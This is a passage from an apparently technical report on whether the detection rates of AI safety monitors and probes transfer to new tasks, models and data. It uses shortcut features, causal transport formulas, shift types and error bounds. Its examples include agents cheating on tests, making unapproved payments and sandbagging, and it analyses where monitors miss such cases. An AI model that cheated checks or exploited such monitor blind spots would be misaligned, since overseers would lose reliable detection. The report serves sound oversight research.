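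Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts would have looked like good evidence of an attack, because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. The percentages depend on the cutoff, and on Llama they range from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

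A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. A dataset may contain the only good examples of some real kind of attack, and a probe trained without it is unlikely to give weight to the features that reveal that attack. The drop in AUROC is ambiguous for the same reason, since leaving out a dataset removes useful examples as well as shortcuts. Removing all 14 shortcut features from Llama's probe lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that those features caused the gap.

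Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. The best, switching off the shortcut features on Gemma, raised leave-one-dataset-out accuracy by 0.7 points. Training the detector so that a second classifier couldn't identify the dataset raised it by 0.4 points, but the results for individual datasets varied a lot between runs. Giving more weight to small datasets or rare categories lowered accuracy slightly, and balancing harmful and harmless cases made almost no difference.

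The seventh remedy suggests that the problem is hard because some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it. Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the datasets. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. Detection of one set of email attacks improved by 21.4 points, but detection of the InjecAgent attacks fell by 34.4.

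Other fields have had similar trouble. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best results from methods designed for unfamiliar data.

David and colleagues had a little more success by changing where the probe reads activations. They added a short fixed text after the user's message, originally to make the probe less sensitive to typing errors, and read the activations at the end of that text. This raised accuracy on left-out datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%. The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rose only from 38.9% to 47.2%.

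### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in medicine and showed its cause more directly. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, but at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) only 1.2% were. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

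Much of the first score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, where telling them apart could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

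Zech and colleagues then built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
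| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the ordinary test. On the Indiana X-rays it did no better, and probably worse. The network with the lowest score on the ordinary test had the highest score in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores have wide margins of error.

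A team building a safety detector can reproduce the setup in the middle row by collecting harmful and harmless cases from every source in the same proportions. That removes the crudest shortcut, which is guessing the label from the source, but others may remain. Half of the prompts in the Jayavibhav dataset are malicious, yet it had the largest drop in Fomin's comparison.

### Does passing one new test predict passing the next?

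Testing on an unfamiliar dataset is more informative than a random split, but a detector that passes one such test could still fail the next. An influential study of image classifiers gave reason for optimism. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary test sets with their accuracy on data from elsewhere, such as satellite photos from later years. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount:

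Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary test) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, and a and b are the same for every model. The line explained 98.4% of the variation between models on the satellite photos and more than 99% on several other test sets. If this held for safety detectors, a developer could pick the detector with the best score on an ordinary held-out test and expect it to do best on other kinds of tasks too.

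The line held less well in the medical example that Miller and colleagues tried. Among models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Even where the line holds, finding a and b requires testing several models on labelled data from the new setting. Ordinary scores also don't distinguish much between detectors when all the scores are nearly perfect. Fomin's four models had cross-validation AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999, and the model with the lowest had the second-best result on left-out datasets.

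The overall trend can hide the reverse trend in part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of cases on which models with better ordinary scores did worse. They found such groups in about half of a set of online comments labelled for toxicity and about three quarters of a set of chest X-rays. Some reversal was expected because an algorithm picked the cases to produce it, but the reversal also appeared in models that the algorithm hadn't used.

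Test sets can also give a false impression of safety if they leave the shortcuts intact. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular benchmarks do this, so a model that relies on a shortcut still benefits from it on the test data. In the hospital example, this would mean testing the network at another pair of hospitals where one again had most of the pneumonia cases and used the same markers.

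Wrong labels can make ordinary test scores even more misleading. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on satellite images in which models with better ordinary scores did worse on new data when the training data contained both wrong labels and a shortcut. Models with better ordinary scores still did better on new data when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors. This could matter for lie detectors, since Hopkins and colleagues had to change about a quarter of their labels.

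Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked directly whether success on one unfamiliar test goes with success on another. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using one of two training datasets, and tested them on seven other datasets at many points during training. The scores could rise together simply because the model was getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, the researchers used partial correlations. For each test d and each point in training t, they calculated how far the model's score was from what its score on the original task would predict:

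e_d(t) = score_d(t) − f_d(original score(t))

where f_d is a curve fitted to the results for that test. They then calculated the correlation between these differences for each pair of tests. Suppose a model that scores 90% on the original task would typically score 70% on test A and 60% on test B. If it scores 75% on A and 66% on B, it has beaten the prediction on both. If this happens regularly, the partial correlation is positive, and doing unexpectedly well on A is a good sign for B.

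Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the correlations between tests. Some pairs of tests had a strong positive correlation and others a negative one, and a pair that correlated positively for one model could correlate negatively for another. Larger models didn't show stronger correlations. Absolute scores also varied widely. One version of OPT 30B, a model from Meta, scored 96.1% on its original task and 86.0% on one unfamiliar test, but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

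This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' 2021 finding that ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy on new data, because Boglioni and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy and looked at what was left. The partial correlations would have no pattern even if ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new data perfectly, since only noise would be left. But one model scores 96.1%, 86.0% and 49.7% on three versions of one task, so the first two scores can be a poor guide to the third.

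The study covered only one kind of task and two older model families with at most 32 billion parameters, trained on 128 examples or fewer. Nobody has run the same analysis on a large set of safety detectors, but the limited evidence from detectors looks similar. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of the direct harmful requests in one left-out dataset, AdvBench, and 42.8% of those in another, HarmBench.

### Choosing what to leave out

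A test should hold out whole units of whatever will be new when the detector is in use. For the coding monitor and the email assistant, that means holding out whole kinds of task, not just some coding sessions.

| What the test leaves out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random cases | New cases from the same datasets |
| Whole datasets | New collections of familiar kinds of misbehaviour |
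| Whole task families | Unfamiliar kinds of work and misbehaviour |
| Every transcript from one subject model | A model the detector has not seen |
| Every case from one interface | A new format, such as tool calls after training on chat |

Leaving out a whole category of data can give a very different result from leaving out one dataset. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the probe correctly classified 71.1% of the direct harmful requests. This fell to 44.6% when Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests together, because the probe could no longer learn from one how to handle the other. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category changed the result by only about one point. A developer therefore can't assume the stricter test will give the same result, or that it will always give a much lower one.

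Datasets that look separate may overlap. Fomin merged two password datasets because they used the same system prompt, and found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All of these were harmless, but the detector may still be trained on some of its test cases. A test that holds out whole subject models also needs both honest and dishonest text from each model. Otherwise the detector may just identify which model wrote the text, as Lin and colleagues' sandbagging classifiers did.

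If several things will change at once when a monitor is deployed, the test should change them together. A monitor might work when a familiar model does email tasks and when a new model does coding tasks, yet fail when the new model does email tasks.

The same rule applies to every choice a developer makes after looking at results, including the threshold. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A developer who picked the best one for each left-out dataset would report performance that no operator could get without labelled cases from the new setting. David and colleagues therefore measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance.

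*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) shows how to check thresholds that were fitted to the test cases. The study used the same 14 models to set and test its thresholds for judging whether a model's safety training was intact. The researchers then left out each model in turn, recalculated the thresholds from the other 13, and classified the one left out. They classified 10 of the 14 correctly, and the threshold for a pass ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out.

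Less obvious choices can also leak information from the test. Fomin chose which layer to read in Gemma and the Qwen models by comparing the layers' leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so those results are probably slightly too good. Choosing a prompt can cause the same problem for prompted monitors, even though they have no training data to leave out. Fomin tried four prompts for a Llama judge, and its detection rate for prompt injections ranged from 11% to 93%, while its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. Someone who picked the best of the four by its test results would be fitting the prompt to the test.

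Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing between versions of the model. For a detector, a developer can set aside one group of units for making all such choices and another for a single final test. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared models that judge whether replies are safe. The researchers finished choosing their models on one set of data before testing them on 42,899 replies based on two outside benchmarks. However, each label described the original prompt, so a model's safe refusal of a harmful request could still count as unsafe.

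## What must stay the same for a detection rate to carry over?

Leaving out whole datasets can show that a detector's performance doesn't carry over, but not which differences between the datasets cause the failure. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences face a similar problem when they test a treatment in one population and want to predict how well it will work in another. They have worked out which differences between populations matter, and their answer also applies to detectors.

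### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Take a treatment T, recovery R and age Z, and suppose that older people seek the treatment more often but recover less often. The diagram has three arrows:

Z → T, Z → R, T → R

An arrow means only that one variable may affect another. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct effect. This diagram has no arrow from T to Z, for example, because treatment can't change anyone's age. Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule by which its causes and some chance factors determine its value. Drawing the diagram doesn't require knowing that rule.

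The recovery rate among people who choose a treatment can differ from the rate if everyone took it, which researchers write as P(r | do(t)). Here the people who choose the treatment are older than average, so their recovery rate is lower than everyone else's would be. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the treatment by chance, which removes the arrow from Z to T.

Diagrams also help researchers work out when one variable carries information about another. If misbehaviour affects the transcript and the transcript affects the alarm, then misbehaviour and alarms are correlated. But once we know the transcript, learning whether the agent misbehaved doesn't help us predict the alarm any better. Learning about a common effect, by contrast, can make independent causes dependent. Two coin tosses are independent, but if we learn that at least one came up tails, then a head on the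 first means a tail on the second.

### From Los Angeles to New York

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) extends these diagrams to pairs of populations. Its selection diagrams add a node S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A variable with no arrow from S is assumed to have the same mechanism in both.

In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment at each age. They want to know the average effect in New York, where people are older and nobody has run a trial. The diagram has an arrow from S to age but none from S to recovery, so it assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The recovery rate in New York is then

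P_NY(r | do(t)) = Σ_z P_LA(r | do(t), z) · P_NY(z)

This is a transport formula. It weights the trial's recovery rate at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age. Suppose 60% of treated people under 50 recover, but only 30% of older people do. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, 51% of treated people in the trial will recover. If only 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, the formula gives a recovery rate of 42% in New York.

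Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, among people with the same treatment and the same values of those variables, recovery doesn't depend on the city. (Formally, R must be independent of S given T and Z in the diagram without the arrows into T.) The formula holds for any S-admissible set of variables that the treatment doesn't affect. If the cities differ only in how often people seek the treatment, its effect is the same in both and no adjustment is necessary.

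Adjusting for the wrong variable can make the estimate worse. Suppose researchers recorded how well each person speaks the local language, but not their age. Fluency is correlated with age but doesn't affect recovery. Half of each city is under 50, so 45% of treated people would recover in either place. In Los Angeles, 80% of older people and 20% of younger people are fluent, so 36% of fluent speakers recover and 54% of the others do. New Yorkers become fluent earlier in life, and 80% of them are fluent. Reweighting the Los Angeles results by fluency would predict a recovery rate of 39.6% in New York, but the true rate is 45%.

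If New York had more fluent speakers because it had more older people, some adjustment would be right. The data can look the same in both cases, so researchers can choose the correct formula only if they know why the cities differ.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) presents an algorithm that determines whether a formula exists. The algorithm takes a selection diagram and either produces a correct formula or finds a pattern of arrows, called an s-hedge, that proves there is none. In the simplest diagram with no formula, the treatment affects recovery, a hidden factor affects both, and S has an arrow to recovery.

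For that diagram, Bareinboim and Pearl built two models that give the same results for every experiment in the first city and for everything researchers could passively observe in either city. Treating everyone in the second city always produces the outcome in one model, but only half the time in the other. No analysis of the available data could tell the two models apart, so the researchers would need new data or a stronger assumption. *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* makes a similar point about transfers that depend on the form of a mechanism, which the arrows alone don't capture. The algorithm also assumes the diagram is right and can't check it.

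### The diagram for a detector

A detection rate is simpler than a treatment effect because it doesn't involve an intervention. Let Y be whether the agent misbehaved, X the transcript and A the alarm. Let Z be the features of the case that affect the transcript, such as the length of the run or the tools available. The main arrows are

Z → X, Y → X, X → A

Z and Y may also be related, for example if agents cheat more on long tasks. For a probe, X is the subject model's activations instead of the transcript.

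Moving from coding to email may change how often the agent misbehaves and how long its runs are, so S has arrows to Y and Z. Suppose it has no arrow to X or A. Then bad runs with the same features are equally likely to raise an alarm in both settings, or in formal terms, A is independent of S given Y and Z. The detection rate in the target setting is

P_target(A=1 | Y=1) = Σ_z P_source(A=1 | Y=1, Z=z) · P_target(Z=z | Y=1)

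The overall detection rate in any setting is the average of the rates at each value of Z, weighted by the share of misbehaviour with that value. Under the independence assumption, a developer can take the rates from the source setting and needs only the weights from the target. The formula also requires overlap, meaning every value of Z found among cases of misbehaviour in the target must also occur among those in the source.

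Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad runs that are short and 50% of those that are long. (Kramár and colleagues found even larger effects of length with some probes.) If 90% of bad coding runs are short, the detection rate for coding is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905

If only 20% of the email assistant's bad runs are short, the rate for email is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59

The monitor works exactly as well as before on each kind of run, but it now misses about four in ten bad runs instead of one in ten.

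The weights must describe only the bad runs. A company can easily measure how long its email runs are, but almost all of them are harmless. If the assistant misbehaves mostly on long tasks, 60% of all its runs might be short even though only 20% of the bad ones are. Using 60% in the formula would give a detection rate of 0.77, which is far too high. Pearl (2012) points out in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that a transport formula specifies which information to take from each study. Here, the hardest information to get is the mix of bad runs in the target. The false alarm rate is easier to estimate, because the same formula applies with Y=0 and harmless runs are plentiful.

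Adding features to Z makes the independence assumption more plausible, but it also divides the data into smaller groups, which makes the estimate less certain. Five yes-or-no features give 32 kinds of bad run, and Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping for testing its coding monitor. If the 50% figure for long runs comes from catching five out of ten, its 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 76%. The estimate for email could then be anywhere from 38% to 80%, even if the other numbers are exact.

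### Differences that block the formula

Misbehaviour may look different in the new setting. An agent that deletes a failing test leaves an obvious trace, while one that writes a program to fool the test may not. The developer can add the kind of cheating to Z and reweight only if both kinds occur in the source setting, because a kind that occurs only in the target has no detection rate in the source setting to reweight.

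Doctors call a similar problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where a disease is common typically has a lower detection rate where the disease is rarer, but also fewer false alarms. Detection rates vary partly because they depend on how severe the disease is, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*. A monitor tested on blatant cheating could likewise have a lower detection rate where most cheating is subtle.

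The overlap condition fails for new tools, just as it fails for tool calls when a detector was tested only on chat. A statistical model could still estimate a detection rate for new tools, but only by extrapolating beyond its data.

A developer can't reweight by task family, because no coding session is an email task. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) describes the same problem with carrying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics, where researchers can't adjust for hospital type because it separates the two groups completely. Task family may be the most worrying difference, but the developer has to describe both families by features they share, such as run length, and assume that the family makes no further difference once those features match.

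A feature that both tasks share, such as run length, can mislead in the same way as language skill in the treatment example. A coding run may be long because the agent kept failing and cheated several times, which gives the monitor several chances to catch it, while an email run may be long because the inbox is full and contain only one bad payment. The detection rate for long coding runs would then overestimate the rate for long email runs.

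The formula can't be used for a probe when the subject model changes, because the same text produces different activations in the new model. This adds an arrow from S to X in the diagram, and no adjustment for task features removes it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar problem with steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its activations. A vector that makes one model more honest on certain prompts may not work on other prompts or models. For a text monitor, there is also an arrow from S to X if the new model leaves different traces when it misbehaves. If the company also changes the monitor's threshold or instructions, that adds an arrow from S to A.

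The diagram uses Y for misbehaviour in both settings, so it can't show whether the meaning of that label has changed. If misbehaviour means deleting tests in one setting and taking any unapproved action in the other, the two detection rates measure different things. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that studies can seem to be about the same thing because they share a phrase such as "legal reasoning", and recommends comparing the object, population, conditions, outcome and period of each study before joining their results.

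This matters when a company combines a detection rate with evidence about what happens after an alarm. Suppose the monitor catches 59% of bad payments, and a separate study finds that human reviewers stop 90% of the bad payments they check. Multiplying the two rates suggests the company will stop 53% of all bad payments, but only if reviewers also stop 90% of the bad payments the monitor flags. If the reviewers in the study saw only obvious fraud, they might stop a much smaller share of those, and the 53% would be too high even if both original rates were correct.

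Finally, researchers often obtain bad cases by instructing a model to misbehave. The instruction affects whether the model misbehaves (Y), but it may also affect the transcript (X) directly, for example if the model mentions the instruction in its reasoning. If the instruction changes the transcript only by causing misbehaviour, it doesn't bias the estimated detection rate, because it changes only how often misbehaviour occurs. If it leaves other traces, the detector may be responding to those. Reweighting can't correct this when every bad case in the source has an instruction and none in the target does.

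This may be part of why Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe did worse on trained secrets than on prompted ones, although training also changes the model.

### Label shift and covariate shift

If the only thing that changes is how common misbehaviour is, the detection rate doesn't change at all. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift:

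P_target(x | y) = P_source(x | y)

A pneumonia outbreak is an example of label shift: more people have the disease, but it produces the same signs on an X-ray. A fixed classifier therefore flags the same share of sick people as before, and the same share of healthy people. For a detector, label shift means that transcripts of misbehaviour look the same in both settings, as do transcripts of honest work.

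Covariate shift is a change in the mix of transcripts while the chance that any given transcript is bad stays the same:

P_target(y | x) = P_source(y | x)

Van Amsterdam (2024) proved in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that different kinds of shift preserve different metrics. Label shift preserves the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and AUROC. Covariate shift preserves perfect calibration, so a detector whose score equals the true probability of misbehaviour for every transcript in the source will also be correct in this way in the target. Preserving calibration also requires overlap, since nobody can check the scores of transcripts that never occur in the source.

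| What differs between the settings | Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC | Perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common misbehaviour is (label shift) | Stay the same | Generally fails |
| Only the mix of transcripts (covariate shift) | Can change | Stays the same |
| What misbehaviour looks like | Can change | Can fail |

If label shift reduces the base rate from 10% to 1%, the detector from the earlier example keeps its 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 64% to 14%.

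Covariate shift can have the opposite effect. Suppose 90% of type 1 transcripts and 10% of type 2 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the detector flags every type 1 transcript and no others. If the two types are equally common, it catches 90% of misbehaviour. If only a tenth of transcripts are type 1, it catches 50%, because half of the misbehaviour is now in type 2, but 90% of its alarms are still correct.

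Which kind of shift is more plausible depends on the direction of cause and effect. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms means inferring a cause from its effects, so doctors can expect label shift when the disease becomes more or less common. Predicting a future heart attack from age and cholesterol goes from causes to an effect, so a change in the mix of patients is covariate shift. Monitoring a finished transcript resembles diagnosis, while predicting from a user's request whether the agent will misbehave is closer to predicting a heart attack. If a grader labels each transcript by a fixed rule, the same transcript gets the same label everywhere, but the detection rate can still change.

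van Amsterdam looked for this pattern in 1,170 studies that retested 342 models for predicting cardiovascular disease. Relative changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the studies tested diagnostic models, and the data didn't include measures of calibration.

Pure label shift may be rare, because whatever makes misbehaviour more common can also change what it looks like. An agent might cheat more often because it has found a subtler way to do it. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simple medical model. In one population, 10.9% of people develop a disease, and a marker for it is right for 30% of the people it flags. In another, 17.6% develop the disease, and the marker is right for 40% of those it flags. Assuming that the marker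 is right equally often in both populations would give 30% for the second, while assuming that its detection and false-alarm rates don't change would give 42.9%. The 42.9% estimate is closer, but only because of how the causes of disease happened to differ in this example.

van Amsterdam also points out that getting the same results on every metric isn't necessarily reassuring. If both AUROC and calibration stay the same, the two settings may not have differed in any important way. A detector whose AUROC holds steady while its calibration changes gives better evidence that it can handle a real difference.

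Under covariate shift, a company could estimate many measures of a detector's performance on the target without labelled cases from it. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) explains how to do this with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. But Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, stress that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without outcome data from the target. For the email assistant, the assumption would be that transcripts with the same recorded features are equally likely to be bad in both settings, and checking it would require labelled email transcripts.

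### Can anyone draw the diagram?

An obvious objection is that nobody knows enough about a new setting to say which arrows are missing. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sharpens this objection. Two populations can differ in how common certain features are, in how strongly those features affect the outcome, and in which causes operate at all, and reweighting corrects only for the first. In one of Khosrowi's examples, extra teaching helps students in one population but lowers their scores in another, where other students look down on those who need it. Knowing how many students get extra teaching wouldn't be enough to predict its effect.

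Researchers could check for the other differences, but this may require so much information about the target that they no longer need the source. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. To check that a monitor catches half of the long bad email runs, a developer would need a good number of those runs, labelled. If the developer had a representative sample of labelled bad email runs of every length, they could measure the detection rate directly.

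Pearl and Bareinboim accept that drawing a selection diagram takes a lot of knowledge, but they argue that justifying any transfer requires that knowledge. They say researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A company that applies its coding detection rate to email without adjustment also makes assumptions about the diagram. It assumes that bad runs in the two settings are equally easy to catch on average, usually because it assumes their features and traces are the same. Reweighting by length relaxes part of this assumption by allowing the lengths to differ.

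This is a good reply to someone who rejects diagrams but still relies on the old detection rate. It doesn't answer Khosrowi, because a company could also decide that it has no grounds for any transfer. Pearl and Bareinboim's method also allows for that conclusion. Drawing an arrow from S to every variable means assuming that the two settings share no mechanism, in which case the source data don't help.

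Developers have an advantage over economists because they built part of the mechanism themselves. If the monitor, its threshold and its inputs are the same in both settings, no arrow runs from S to the alarm. Every effect of misbehaviour on the alarm also passes through the transcript, so most of the uncertainty is about whether bad runs with the same features leave the same traces. Khosrowi discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's strategy of comparing populations only at bottlenecks like this, without tracing the whole mechanism. But Khosrowi doubts that the strategy can predict effects nobody has yet observed, and a developer who has never seen the email assistant misbehave has no bad transcripts from it to compare.

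Data can sometimes replace knowledge of the causal diagram. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, combine a trial in one population with ordinary health records from another. Their method looks for a set of variables that makes the trial results match the pattern in the records. When such a set exists, the method can estimate the treatment's effect in the second population. The records must include outcomes, so using the method for a detector would require knowing which target cases were bad.

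A developer with several labelled source settings can run a weaker check by comparing the detection rates for long runs across them. If the rates differ widely, length doesn't fully explain the differences between settings, and the developer needs other features. If the rates agree, the assumption is more plausible for email, though email could still differ. Evidence for only some of the missing arrows may still narrow the target's error rate to a range, as *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) does for classifiers.

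## How far could performance fall if those conditions cannot be shown?

A developer who can't show that misbehaviour leaves the same traces in two settings can't calculate the detection rate in the new one, but may still be able to calculate a lower bound. How high that bound is depends on what the developer is willing to assume.

### When tests cover only some of the misbehaviour

Suppose a company sorts the email assistant's possible misconduct into kinds, or strata, and tests its monitor on some of them. It expects 70% of the assistant's bad actions to fall in the tested strata, where the monitor catches 90%, and it assumes nothing about the rest. The monitor might catch all of the other 30% or none of it, so the overall detection rate D lies in the range

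c·d ≤ D ≤ c·d + (1 − c)

where c is the share of bad actions in the tested strata and d is the detection rate there. With these numbers, D is between 0.63 and 0.93.

More test cases of the same kinds would make d more precise, but the range would still be 1 − c wide. Even a perfect score on those kinds would raise the floor only to 0.70. Testing the monitor on another 10% of the misconduct, with the same 90% result, would raise it to 0.72.

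*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) says that when evidence supports only a range of values, a regulator should ask whether the proposed action is justified throughout that range. By that standard, a company that needs to catch 70% of bad actions shouldn't rely on this monitor, because the range extends below 70%, even though most of it is above.

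The least certain number is c, because a company that has never seen the assistant misbehave has to guess it. If c could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, the floor drops to 0.45.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, by Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, gives the general form of this calculation. Their method considers every causal model that fits the source data and agrees with the selection diagram, then finds the one in which the classifier does worst. In a simulated example, one classifier had error rates of 1% and 4% in two source settings, but 49% in one possible target and 90% in the worst. A developer going by the source results would have picked it over a second classifier, which used only a feature whose mechanism couldn't change and had error rates of 3% and 5% in the sources and about 5% in the worst target.

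These bounds require a correct selection diagram, so Khosrowi's doubts about drawing one apply here too. The bounds also matter less once a developer has labelled cases from the target. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) shows that with enough such cases, the information from the sources becomes obsolete.

### When no kind of bad case becomes much more common

The reweighting formula requires the exact mix of bad cases in the target. A developer who doesn't know the mix might still be able to limit how far it can move. Let m(z) be the miss rate for bad cases of kind z, and assume it is the same in both settings. If no kind is more than B times as common among the target's bad cases as among the source's, then

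target miss rate = Σ m(z)·P_target(z) ≤ B · Σ m(z)·P_source(z) = B × source miss rate

If each kind of bad case can grow to at most five times its original share of bad cases (B = 5), a 5% miss rate can rise to at most 25%. It reaches 25% if the monitor misses every case of one kind and catches all others, and that kind grows from 5% to 25% of bad cases.

The bound is useful only when the original miss rate is low. Anthropic's coding monitor missed 17% of real oversteps, so a factor of five would allow it to miss 85%. Small samples also weaken the bound. If a monitor misses 5 bad cases out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate extends to about 11%, so the bound would rise to about 56%.

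No finite B exists for a kind of misbehaviour that never occurs in the source, but a developer can combine this bound with the previous one. If 70% of bad cases are of tested kinds and the monitor misses at most 25% of those, it catches at least 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5% of all bad cases.

One way to get B is to choose the mix of bad cases in the test. If the test contains five kinds in equal numbers, each makes up 20% of the bad cases. None can be more than five times as common in the target, because its share there cannot exceed 100%. This guarantee covers only those five kinds and assumes that each is as easy to catch in the target as in the test.

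Another way is to infer the size of the hidden changes from the visible ones. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tried this in *Beyond Reweighting*, using 680 studies from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. Participants' age, politics and other recorded traits didn't fully explain the differences in results between sites. But on a standard scale, the unexplained part was often smaller than the measured difference in traits. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable, and much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst case.

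But those laboratories were all trying to run the same experiment. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold if, for example, one study recruits university students and the next only middle-aged people. Moving a monitor from coding to email looks more like that change in population than like a repeat of the same experiment.

### A bound from unlabelled data

A well-known bound avoids sorting cases into kinds at all. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from both settings to limit a classifier's target error, which is the share of all cases it gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ,

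ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·dist(S, T) + 4·√[(2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The first term, ε_S(h), is the error of detector h in the source setting.

The second measures how much the settings differ, using classifiers of the detector's type. Any two such classifiers disagree at some rate in each setting. Half the distance is the largest change in that rate between the settings for any pair of classifiers.

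The third term allows for the fact that the developer estimates the distance from only m unlabelled cases per setting. It grows with v, the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this type of classifier is. (For a linear probe that reads k numbers, v is k + 1.)

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this type could achieve.

The proof compares the detector with that best classifier. In the target, the detector can be wrong only where the best classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half the distance, and in the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

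Suppose the coding monitor is a probe that reads 4,096 activations and misclassifies 6.5% of coding sessions, like the detector in the report's first table. The company collects 100,000 unlabelled cases from each setting and sets δ at 5%. The third term alone is then 4.0, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than a billion unlabelled cases from each.

Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the bound would be too loose to be useful, because the distance itself is large. The company can estimate a minimum for it by training a classifier to tell the two settings apart. If the classifier is wrong about a share e of the cases from each setting, the distance is at least 2(1 − 2e). With e = 5%, half the distance is at least 0.9, so the bound on the monitor's error is at least 96.5% before adding λ, while a coin toss would be wrong half the time. The distance is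 large because coding sessions and emails are easy to tell apart, whether or not their differences affect the monitor.

Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. They say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. When they moved from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews, the distance alone was well above ½. More distant sources still led to higher errors, so the distance was useful for comparing sources.

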